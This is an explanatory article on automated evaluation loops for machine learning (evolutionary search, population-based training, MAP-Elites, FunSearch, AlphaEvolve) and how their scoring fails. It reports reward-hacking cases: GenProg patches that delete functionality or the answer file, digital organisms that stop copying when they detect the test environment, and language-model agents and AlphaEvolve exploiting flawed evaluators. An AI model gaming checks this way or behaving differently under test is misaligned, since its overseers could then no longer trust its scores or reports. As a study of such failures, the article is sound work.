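# Automated evaluation loops for machine learning: fitness functions that run without human supervision, and how they fail

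## How an automated evaluation loop works

An automated evaluation loop is a program that searches for better programs, models or agents without a person judging the results. The loop generates a candidate, runs it, scores it, keeps or discards it, and builds the next candidate from what it has kept. Evolutionary search of this kind is among the oldest ideas in AI, and it takes its terms from biology. The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's behaviour into a number, and the population is the set of candidates. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, report that search algorithms have designed antennas that NASA flew in space and produced patentable circuit designs. More recent loops use language models to write the candidates, and have produced new mathematical constructions and faster code.

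In pseudocode the loop is short:

```
store = [initial candidate, with its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent    = select(store)
    candidate = generate(parent)
    score     = evaluate(candidate)
    store     = update(store, candidate, score)
return the highest-scoring candidate
```

The `generate` step can be crude. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) made new neural networks by taking a parent network and randomly reconnecting one link or swapping one operation for another (*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*). FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model instead. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) put two earlier programs into the prompt, in order of score, and had the model write a third (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). Lecture notes from the University of Virginia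 go further and describe using a coding agent, which can test and debug a candidate before submitting it.

A person writes the `evaluate` step before the search starts. Users of AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, supply a function that takes a solution and returns one or more numbers to maximise (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). If the aim is to find a large graph with some property, the function runs the candidate program to get a graph, checks that the property holds and returns the graph's size.

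From then on, the search improves the score that function returns. The designers' goal may be different, such as a classifier that works on future photographs. The score is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Raising the score without matching progress toward the goal is called reward hacking or specification gaming. In the graph example, the proxy and the goal are almost the same, which is a large part of why mathematics suits these loops so well.

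### One round of population-based training

Population-based training is a small, complete example of the loop. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues developed it at DeepMind to tune hyperparameters (*Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, 2017). Hyperparameters are settings that ordinary training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a network's weights. Several networks train side by side, each with its own settings. Periodically, the weak networks replace their weights with those of a strong one and continue training with slightly altered settings.

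Suppose four models are learning to classify images. After each model trains for a few thousand steps, the evaluator records the percentage of images the model labels correctly.

| Model | Learning rate | Score | What happens next | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 61 | continues | 0.001 |
| B | 0.003 | 68 | continues | 0.003 |
| C | 0.010 | 72 | continues | 0.010 |
| D | 0.030 | 40 | copies C, then multiplies the rate by 0.8 | 0.008 |

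Model D comes last, so it copies C's weights and learning rate, a step Jaderberg and colleagues call "exploit". In the "explore" step, D multiplies the copied rate by either 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random. Here it draws 0.8. D now scores 72, the same as C, and differs from C only in its learning rate. After more training, the scores might be 66, 71, 75 and 77. A is now last, so it copies D, draws 1.2 and ends up with a rate of 0.0096, without anyone choosing that rate or deciding when to change it. Three of the four models now descend from C's weights.

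(The real populations were larger, from 10 to 80 in the reinforcement-learning experiments. In one version, any model in the bottom 20% copied a random member of the top 20%.)

Jaderberg and colleagues use a toy problem to show why copying helps. The quantity to maximise is 1.2 − (x² + y²), which peaks at 1.2 when x and y are both zero. The two workers cannot optimise it directly, so one climbs 1.2 − x² and the other climbs 1.2 − y², both starting from x = y = 0.9. Without copying, the first worker drives x to zero but never changes y, so it finishes near 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The second finishes at the same value because it never changes x. If the weaker worker copies the stronger every four steps and then slightly changes its direction, the pair reaches the true peak, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

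The toy problem also shows that the method is attractive because it can select on a different quantity from the one training improves. That quantity can be almost anything a computer can calculate. In a translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues selected on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Training usually cannot optimise BLEU directly.

That experiment used a validation set and a test set of sentences, and the difference between them matters for every loop. The loop scores candidates on the validation set repeatedly during its search. The winner's score on that set is biased upward because the loop chose the winner for that score. A held-out test uses data or tasks that played no part in the search or selection. Against a heavily hand-tuned baseline, population-based training raised BLEU from 23.71 to 24.23 on the validation set and from 22.30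 to 22.65 on the test set. Roughly two thirds of the gain also appeared on the test set, though a difference this small could be noise.

For image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues also used different metrics for selection and reporting. Both were versions of the Inception score, which rates generated images by feeding them to a trained classifier. They selected models using a small classifier trained on the CIFAR image collection and reported the standard score, which uses a classifier trained on the larger ImageNet collection, because selecting on the standard score might have overfitted the models to it. The CIFAR-based score rose from 6.39 to 6.80, and the standard score rose from 6.45 to 6.89. The rise in both scores suggests that the models did not simply overfit to one classifier. It is weaker evidence that the images improved, because the two scores are closely related and probably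 miss many of the same flaws.

### Omission, defect and luck

A high score can mislead for three separate reasons, and a check that exposes one can easily miss the others.

The first kind of failure is omission, where the proxy leaves out part of the goal. For example, a delivery firm might evolve route-planning programs and score them by total distance driven. The winning program could cut the distance by 9% but give one driver a fourteen-hour shift. The evaluator would have measured distance correctly, but the score didn't include drivers' working hours.

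Population-based training selects models on their current performance, but its designers want the best model at the end of training. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it. Greedy selection on the current score misses benefits that arrive later, so the resulting networks can end up worse than hand-tuned ones.

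A defect is a fault in the evaluator that makes it return a different number from the one its designers meant to compute. Suppose they want the share of 500 quiz questions that a program answers correctly, but the code divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions attempted. A program that answers one easy question correctly and skips the other 499 would score 100%.

Luck can mislead an evaluation loop even when the proxy is good and the code has no bugs. If a hundred game-playing agents each have a long-run win rate of 50% and each play 20 games, the chance that at least one wins 15 or more is about 88%. A loop that keeps the top scorer will then record a win rate of at least 75% for an agent whose true rate is 50%.

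Scoring a candidate again on fresh games exposes luck, but not the other two problems, because the route planner will save its 9% every time and the quiz program will get its 100%. A held-out test has the same limit when it reuses the same scoring code. It catches a candidate that happened to suit the validation data, but an omission or a defect in the scoring affects the test score too.

Reward hacking exploits omissions and defects, whereas a candidate that scores well by luck has exploited nothing. It can be hard to tell an omission from a defect. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve exploited "leaky" verifiers, which used a discrete approximation of a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive. This could be called an omission if the designers knowingly accepted the approximation,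 or a defect if they believed it was good enough. "Defect" seems the more useful label, because the intended condition was clear and the code failed to enforce it.

Defects in the evaluator probably matter more as the generating model improves. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports that when language-model agents worked on a circle-packing problem, the more capable models exploited the evaluator at higher rates. The trend is suggestive at best, because the result covers one problem and a handful of models. But the mechanism is plausible, since an agent that can read and edit a codebase can also inspect the scoring code.

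### What the loop keeps

The simplest policy is to keep only the best candidate. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei et al., 2026) uses this policy as its baseline. The loop takes the highest-scoring program so far, generates N variations, scores them, and repeats from whichever program now scores highest. This takes little compute and often works well, but it is also the policy most vulnerable to a wrong score. Once a candidate with an inflated score takes first place, all later candidates descend from it, and a real improvement has to beat the inflated score before it can become a parent.

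Keeping a population spreads that risk. Real and colleagues kept 100 networks. In each cycle they drew 25 at random, trained a child of the most accurate one, and added it to the population. They then discarded the oldest network. The usual rule discards the worst of the sample instead, so a network that scored well by luck in training can survive the whole experiment and have many children. When the oldest is discarded, a design can persist only through its descendants, each of which has to be trained from scratch and scored again. They offer this explanation partly as speculation, but discarding the oldest also did better in a toy search space they built, where a noisy score was the only difficulty.

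This rule is meant to filter out designs that scored well by luck. It should do little about bugs in the scoring code, since a design that benefits from a bug will benefit again after retraining.

FunSearch divides its population into islands that evolve separately. Every four hours it wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each from the top program of a surviving island. This stops one early success from taking over the search. But a program with an inflated score keeps its island from being wiped and can be used to restart others. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single such program can dominate the choice of parents until the rest of the search is effectively meaningless.

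Some loops keep an archive of varied candidates. In MAP-Elites, Mouret and Clune's algorithm, the user picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that combination of features. At each step, the algorithm picks a random occupied cell, makes a changed copy of the candidate in it, and measures the copy's features and performance. It stores the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the candidate already there. Candidates compete only within a cell, so a short, heavy robot can stay in the archive even if a tall, light one performs better.

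The archive was designed for problems where every score is accurate but the route to the best design runs through worse ones. A loop that accepts only improvements stops at the first local optimum, so the grid keeps mediocre but unusual designs that may lead to better ones. It gives less protection against inflated scores. Because parents come from random cells, a candidate with an inflated score does not take over at once, but its descendants can benefit from the same scoring error and win neighbouring cells one at a time.

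Luck is a particular problem here because each cell compares its candidates separately and keeps the one with the highest recorded score. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) notes that under uncertain scoring, ordinary archives favour "lucky" solutions over better or more varied ones. In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, researchers used MAP-Elites to train a simulated one-legged hopper. The best hopper in the archive had a recorded score of 2,648, but when the researchers watched it again, it hopped forward a few steps and fell over. The evaluator had scored each candidate on a single attempt, so one good run was enough to keep a place in the archive.

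*A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020) gives a sense of the scale. With one evaluation per candidate, the archive filled up with 2,937 swarm controllers. Only 823 of them, or 28%, remained after a second round that evaluated each controller 20 times. With five evaluations per candidate during the search, the archive held 1,957 controllers and 857 remained. So the more careful search stored about a thousand fewer candidates and kept slightly more. (Some of the shrinkage is mechanical, because no new search ran to refill the cells that emptied.)

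Researchers still disagree about which policy finds the highest scores. Assumpção and colleagues, in *CodeEvolve* (2025), call MAP-Elites "clearly necessary" for beating AlphaEvolve's results on their benchmarks. They also found that some migration between islands was crucial but too much reduced diversity. Gupta and colleagues tested 30 search designs on 12 pairings of a language model with a mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million generated candidates, and found that no design was reliably best. Storing more top candidates brought no significant gain by itself, and occasionally picking a parent at random from the full history helped in some pairings and hurt in others.

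Gupta and colleagues have the stronger statistical evidence. They compared five runs of each design with a pool of 30 or 100 baseline runs, and they list *CodeEvolve* among the earlier studies that used three runs. But they tested only three problems and models of modest size, so an archive might still help elsewhere. Both studies judged designs by the scores they reached, so neither shows which policy works best when the score itself is wrong.

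### What an unattended evaluator needs

An evaluator that runs without supervision cannot rely on human judgement. Novikov and colleagues accept that this limits AlphaEvolve, and they leave out tasks that need manual experiments.

The fitness function also has to use little computation, because the loop calls it so often. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its language model, typically with 150 processors doing the scoring. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer candidates and can use around 100 hours of computation to evaluate each one. It saves computation by running easy tests first and giving harder ones only to the candidates that pass. Reducing the computation often means leaving something out of the evaluation. Real and colleagues scored 20,000 networks in about a week on 450 graphics processors by training small versions for 25 passes over the data. They then enlarged the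 best few and trained those for 600 passes. The small network's accuracy turned out to be a good proxy for the large one's, but they could only know that after the full-size runs.

Repeatable scores make it less likely that a candidate is selected by luck. In AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, the evaluator is typically deterministic code, so the same output always gets the same score. Where chance is part of the task, as in games, the evaluator can average over several attempts. In one version of population-based training, a model copied another only if the other's last ten results were better according to a statistical test.

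The score also needs to distinguish a bad candidate from a slightly less bad one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues list this among the conditions under which FunSearch works best. A yes-or-no score can't guide the search to its first success, which is the hard part. Their example of a suitable problem is MAX-SAT, where the goal is to satisfy as many of a list of logical conditions as possible, and the number satisfied so far is a usable score from the start. Georgiev and colleagues worked on a puzzle about cylinders that must all touch one another, and found that the search was faster and more successful when they used a continuous score based on the distances between cylinders rather than a count of those touching.

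The last requirement is resistance to exploitation, which can conflict with gradation. For example, the task might be to fit two circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best legal arrangement puts the circles in opposite corners, with radii that add up to about 0.586. A strict evaluator returns the sum of the radii for a legal arrangement and zero for any other. This evaluator is hard to exploit, but it gives circles that overlap slightly the same zero as circles that coincide, so the score can't guide the search from a near miss to a legal arrangement.

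A graded evaluator might return the sum of the radii minus a quarter of the overlap, where overlap is the sum of the radii minus the distance between the centres. For given radii, a small overlap now scores higher than a large one, so the search can improve step by step. But the designers meant to forbid overlap, and this evaluator only lowers the score for it. Two circles of radius 0.5 placed exactly on top of each other in the middle of the square have radii that add up to 1 and an overlap of 1, so they score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is higher than any legal arrangement.

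A large enough penalty can prevent cheating and still preserve the slope. For two circles, a few lines of algebra show that overlapping no longer raises the score if the evaluator subtracts more than about 0.414 times the overlap. Most things people want to evolve have no such formula, so designers discover that the penalty was too small when the winning candidate breaks the rules.

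## Simulated evolution: early loops that found faults in their tests

Researchers in artificial life and evolutionary computation have seen simulated evolution exploit faults in their tests since at least the early 1990s, but they rarely published these cases. They fixed the fault, reran the experiment and told the story at conferences. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected the stories by sending a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 anecdotes and made their contributors co-authors. The accounts are therefore first-hand, though some concern experiments that were by then more than twenty years old.

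The collection does not report how often fitness functions fail. Lehman and colleagues describe it as a "greatest hits", and people had little reason to submit stories about fitness functions that worked. They think the most common source of surprise in such algorithms is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select, but they leave a survey of the field to future work. The stories are better evidence of how scores fail and how much work the repairs took than of how often scores fail. Other researchers did count the failures in one area, automatic program repair.

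### Creatures that fell over

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies of jointed blocks and a small evolved network to drive the joints. He wanted them to walk, crawl or otherwise propel themselves across the ground, and the fitness function was their average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced a population of tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

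A rough calculation shows why taller bodies scored higher. When a rigid column topples about its base, its centre of mass moves sideways by half the column's height. A column 4 metres tall therefore moves 2 metres, an average of 0.2 metres per second over the trial, without using a muscle. Every mutation that makes the column slightly taller raises the score slightly. A working leg is harder to evolve in small steps, because several parts have to move in a coordinated way before it raises the score at all.

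The score left out the requirement that a creature keep itself moving. Sims fixed this by running each simulation without muscle forces or friction until the creature's centre of mass settled at its lowest height, and only then starting to time it. Later creatures shuffled, hopped and crawled like inchworms.

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work to evolve jumping, found that fixing a fitness function once may not be enough. He first scored the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were motionless towers. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now seemed to jump almost ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw one with a heavy head on a long thin pole kick off, topple head-first and swing its foot into the air. With both measures, a tall body could score well without jumping.

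### Energy from a faulty simulator

Sims also scored swimming by speed, but the simulator was inaccurate for fast movements. It used Euler's method, which treats velocities and forces as constant during each time step. This works well for slow movements, but the errors add up for fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the energy that these errors created drove them through the water at high speed.

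The size of the effect is easy to work out for a weight on a frictionless spring. Each Euler step multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (2πf·Δt)², where f is the number of swings per second and Δt is the length of the step. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy each second, which a researcher might never notice. A weight that swings ten times per second gains about fiftyfold. (Sims's creatures were more complicated than this, and water drag would have absorbed some of the gain.)

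Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a different bug. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. Sims patched both faults, and the published simulator used an integration method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step accordingly.

Nick Cheney and colleagues introduced a similar defect while trying to save computation. Their simulator took longer time steps for soft robots with fewer cells, because the team assumed that small bodies were more stable. Robots evolved that had only a few cells, and during the long steps their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected contact. The force that pushed the cells back out made the robots vibrate across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator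 chose its time step.

Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a score that favoured low forces on the aircraft and pilot. He became suspicious when controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store correctly, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model and tried again. The next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration without fixing the model further.

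### Program repairs that passed the tests

Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues introduced GenProg in 2009. It evolves patches intended to fix a bug in a program without breaking anything else the program should do. The fitness function counts the tests that a patched program passes, usually giving extra weight to tests that expose the bug. A version for assembly code typically used five tests that the program already passed and one that it failed (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, 2010).

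*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes one of the first programs that GenProg worked on, a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. The server had five tests for ordinary behaviour such as fetching a page, but none of them used POST properly, and GenProg closed the hole by removing POST. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The patched program always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

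Besides these omissions, GenProg's evaluators had defects. In one project, the evaluator compared each program's output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, and because of how the comparison worked, the whole population then received perfect scores. In another project, the testing code misread an error signal, so a program that always crashed counted as passing.

Schulte and colleagues ran candidates in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps a misbehaving program away from the real one. This protects the host but not an answer file that candidates can reach. Weimer recommends a much simpler precaution, checking before the search starts whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass the tests.

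Lehman and colleagues report that in all their GenProg cases, better scoring or a ban on certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs. A systematic review, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015), suggests that this was not typical. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. The review found that for 37 of those 55, no patch gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error. The other 18 defects had at least one patch that really passed, and GenProg had correctly fixed 2 of them. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to deleting part of the program.

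Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch and reran GenProg where it had failed. It produced no patches. They think one likely explanation is that few or no correct repairs exist among the edits GenProg can make. In that case, a stricter evaluator can reject false repairs but can't help the search find a true one. Another likely explanation is that most of the defects had only one failing test, so the score gave no credit for getting closer.

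The 2-in-105 figure makes GenProg look somewhat worse than it was, because 36 of the "defects" were deliberate changes to what the software did. But the other patches do seem to have been wrong, since for each one Qi and colleagues had a test on which the defect still appeared.

### A radio instead of an oscillator

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a loop that scored real circuits. A computer set the switches that connected ten transistors, measured the output and bred new designs from the best ones. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, that runs at 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors engineers normally use for timing.

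Early attempts rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation, and failed because random circuits almost never oscillate. The later fitness function therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. If the output's frequency was above 60 cycles per second, the function also rewarded it for being steady and close to the target. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target.

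Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, rather than oscillating. Rewarding noise had helped the search improve circuits gradually, but it also allowed amplifiers to score. Because the designers knew they were rewarding noise, this fault is best called an omission. Luck may also have contributed, since the evaluator sampled each circuit for only two milliseconds, and an unsteady signal can look steady over so short a time.

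Bird and Layzell do not report fixing the test. A longer measurement would probably have caught the fluctuating frequency, and scoring the circuits again in a shielded room would have removed the radio signals. But shielding would not have removed every dependence on the laboratory, and the score did not measure whether a circuit worked elsewhere. Some of the real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and swapping transistors for nominally identical ones could change the frequency by up to 30%.

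### Organisms that stopped copying under test

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space in a computer. They have no explicit fitness function, because programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. A program can earn extra processing time, and so copy itself faster, by performing certain tasks on numbers it receives as input.

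Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. This work was part of *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (Wilke, Wang and colleagues, 2001), which tested the theory that selection at such rates favours families of related programs with the highest average copying rate, even if the fastest single program belongs to another family. To separate this effect from ordinary improvement, Ofria wanted to stop copying rates from rising. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent.

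Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the test, which was supposed to measure copying under normal conditions, recorded them as harmless.

Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. That helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the valuable tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow enough to pass the test, and if it passed, its descendants copied faster afterwards. Each organism passed or failed by chance, but offspring inherited the tendency to behave randomly, so selection could act on it.

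More testing would have reduced the problem without removing it. If an organism performs a task half the time, its chance of skipping the task in ten independent tests is about one in a thousand, but an organism that performs it 5% of the time still has a 60% chance of skipping it in all ten. The successful fix tracked copying rates along each line of descent during the experiment and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

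### Why random variation is enough

Mutation in these loops was random, and selection favored a longer body as much as a better stride if both added the same speed. The loops could therefore exploit a fault in the test without understanding it. Later loops use language models to write the variations, and a model may be able to read the scoring code, but exploitation doesn't require reading it.

The outcome depends on how easily random changes reach each kind of high score. Suppose one edit in a thousand deletes the code that a failing test uses, and a real repair needs three particular edits, each also with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Schulte and colleagues used populations of 40 for at most ten generations, or roughly 400 candidates. If each candidate were an independent random draw, the chance of finding the deletion would be about 33%, and the chance of finding the repair would be less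 than one in a million. Selection can improve the chance of a repair only if the score rises after the first or second correct edit.

Experiments on program repair fit this account. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that can do little except remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of random source code mutations that are harmless at about 30%, so a candidate can often lose or rearrange some code and still pass the tests it passed before.

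### Unexpected solutions

Searches that don't account for what their designers had in mind can also produce good results. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to build a collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could keep walking after damage. The algorithm sorted gaits into cells by the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground would stay empty. The search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

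Babak Hodjat's team, which was evolving rules to route signals, had the opposite experience to Feldt's. The winning programs seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The team suspected a bug in the scoring and tested the programs on every possible input, but they were right each time. They needed fewer rules because they relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

An unexpected solution, unlike an exploit, advances the intended goal as well as the score. Researchers can tell which one a strange design is by measuring the goal with a method that doesn't share the evaluator's fault. Hodjat's team tested every input, Krcah watched the jumps, and Bird and Layzell used an oscilloscope.

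This only works if the designers can say what the goal was, and that sometimes depends on how they mean to use the result. For example, one digital organism followed a trail of food and stopped exactly at the end, which it had no way to sense, because it had evolved a step counter. Lehman and colleagues count this as a success, and it is an elegant solution when the trail's length is known, but it would presumably work poorly on trails in general.

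Deleting code can also be a legitimate repair. Le Goues and colleagues, who include GenProg's developers, describe a patch to the directory server OpenLDAP that removed a faulty loop for checking large request labels. The patch limited the labels to 127, but the software defines only 30, so its behaviour stayed the same in practice. They argue that a patch that sacrifices a rarely used function may be acceptable if it closes a severe security hole while no human is available. That seems right for an emergency, but it would not justify leaving a web server permanently without POST.

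The evolved radio is the hardest of these cases to classify. It was useless as an oscillator, but the loop had built a radio receiver from parts that nobody had chosen as sensors. Bird and Layzell were also interested in how new senses evolve, and they regarded it as a success for that purpose.

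## AlphaEvolve: program search scored by mathematical checkers

Many mathematical answers are easier to check than Bird and Layzell's circuits, which had to be examined with an oscilloscope to find out what they were doing. A short calculation can show whether two circles overlap or whether a graph contains a triangle. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for answers of this kind and for faster or simpler code. Its users still found that some of their evaluators accepted wrong answers.

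### One round of AlphaEvolve

A user starts with a seed program. It has to run, but it can be very poor, with functions that just return a constant. Special comments mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may rewrite. The scoring function, `evaluate`, is outside those blocks, so AlphaEvolve doesn't edit it.

AlphaEvolve keeps scored programs in a database. In each round it samples one program as the parent and several others as inspiration, then builds a prompt from their code and scores. The user can add instructions, equations or whole papers. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage from the parent and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs `evaluate` on the new program and adds the program and its scores to the database. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is faster and so produces more candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally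 makes better suggestions.

AlphaEvolve's language model replaces the random mutation used in GenProg, and it can draw on published mathematics. When Georgiev and colleagues posed a problem whose best answer is the familiar bell curve, AlphaEvolve proposed the curve immediately or within two rounds. Bad suggestions do little harm because they score poorly and the search discards them. Some may even help, since runs that used only the stronger model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model added variety.

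AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code in any language, and stronger models improve its results. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and gained nothing from larger models.

### An evaluator for circle packing

One of the problems in both AlphaEvolve papers is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The evaluator's input is a list of 26 circles, each with a centre (x, y) and a radius r. A minimal version could look like this:

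```
def evaluate(circles):
    if there are not exactly 26 circles: return 0
    for each circle (x, y, r):
        if r < 0: return 0
        if x - r < -tolerance or x + r > 1 + tolerance: return 0
        if y - r < -tolerance or y + r > 1 + tolerance: return 0
    for each pair (x1, y1, r1), (x2, y2, r2):
        distance = sqrt((x1 - x2)^2 + (y1 - y2)^2)
        if distance < r1 + r2 - tolerance: return 0
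    return the sum of the radii
```

The first loop checks that every circle lies inside the square, and the second checks that no two overlap. Only a packing that passes both gets a score. The tolerance is there because computers normally store numbers in floating point, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and rounding can make two circles that touch exactly appear to overlap slightly.

Georgiev and colleagues used a graded score instead for a related problem, packing copies of a shape into the smallest possible larger copy of that shape. They set the overlap penalty high enough that no local optimum could contain overlapping shapes. AlphaEvolve then improved on the best known packings of 11 and 12 hexagons.

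### Search mode and generalizer mode

A candidate program can output an answer directly, such as a list of circles. Georgiev and colleagues tried this on their first problem, but progress was slow because each call to the language model produced only one answer. They then switched to "search mode", in which each candidate is a search program that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best answer it can. The program's score is the score of that answer. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of quick trials.

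Each search program starts from the best answer found so far. Early in a run, the best-scoring programs may search broadly, while later ones may make fine adjustments. The last program might therefore be of little use on its own, but that doesn't matter if the user only wants the packing.

In "generalizer mode", by contrast, the user wants a program that works for every size of a problem. The program's score is its average performance over a range of sizes. The prompt can show the best answers for small cases, so that the model might spot a pattern that extends to large ones.

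AlphaEvolve had one success with Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The finite version of the problem is to find the smallest such set on a grid where arithmetic wraps round at a prime number. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction very slightly smaller than the best known one, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The evaluator could only test a list of primes, so the result still needed a proof. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote one, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In four and five dimensions, the mathematicians checked the proofs by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* states that any mathematical discovery by an AI system needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert to certify it.

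An evaluator that tests only some input sizes can miss part of the goal. A puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. The prompt asked for a program that worked on n × n grids for any n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the optimum for all of those, including the 2,112 tiles needed for the puzzle's 2025 × 2025 grid, where a simple method takes 4,048. The program was optimal for only some of the other sizes.

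Even very large test cases can be too small to show a construction's long-run growth rate. In a problem about sets of numbers that grow slowly under both addition and multiplication, AlphaEvolve seemed to beat the known growth rate when tested on primes near a billion. The scores were accurate, but Georgiev and colleagues analysed the construction and concluded that its advantage would disappear at larger sizes.

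### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36, which leaves 8 where it fell short. A few results give a sense of the range:

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve | Outcome |
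|---|---|---|---|
| Most spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | improved |
| Most points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 | improved |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.912 | 2.895 | improved |
| Lowest energy of 282 electrons on a sphere | 37,147.2944 | 37,147.2944 | matched |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 380 | missed |

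(A sequence has discrepancy 2 if the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on never add up to more than 2 or less than −2, whatever the value of d.)

In some of the 36 matches, the known result was already provably the best possible, so AlphaEvolve could not have improved on it. Others involved several famous conjectures, for which it found the examples mathematicians already knew but no counterexample.

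Most of the improvements were small, and other researchers soon beat some of them with more specialised methods. AlphaEvolve's main advantage was how little work each problem took. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the study's authors, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team got comparable ones in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields. Expertise still helped. On the discrepancy problem, AlphaEvolve had reached only 200 terms before the researchers suggested a type of sequence to try, and with that hint it reached 380 in the same amount of time.

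Graded scores helped on some problems. With the distance-based score for touching cylinders, the total squared error for seven cylinders fell to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, which was small enough for mathematicians to attempt a rigorous proof that an exact solution exists. With eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003. This suggests that no solution exists for eight, but a failed search can't prove it.

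A pass-or-fail check can also be enough. When packing smaller squares into a larger one, AlphaEvolve matched the best known results for seven numbers of squares, even though every invalid arrangement scored minus infinity. It fell short in some larger cases, but Georgiev and colleagues did not run the same problem with a graded score, so the strict check may not be the reason.

### How a tolerance lets in a false solution

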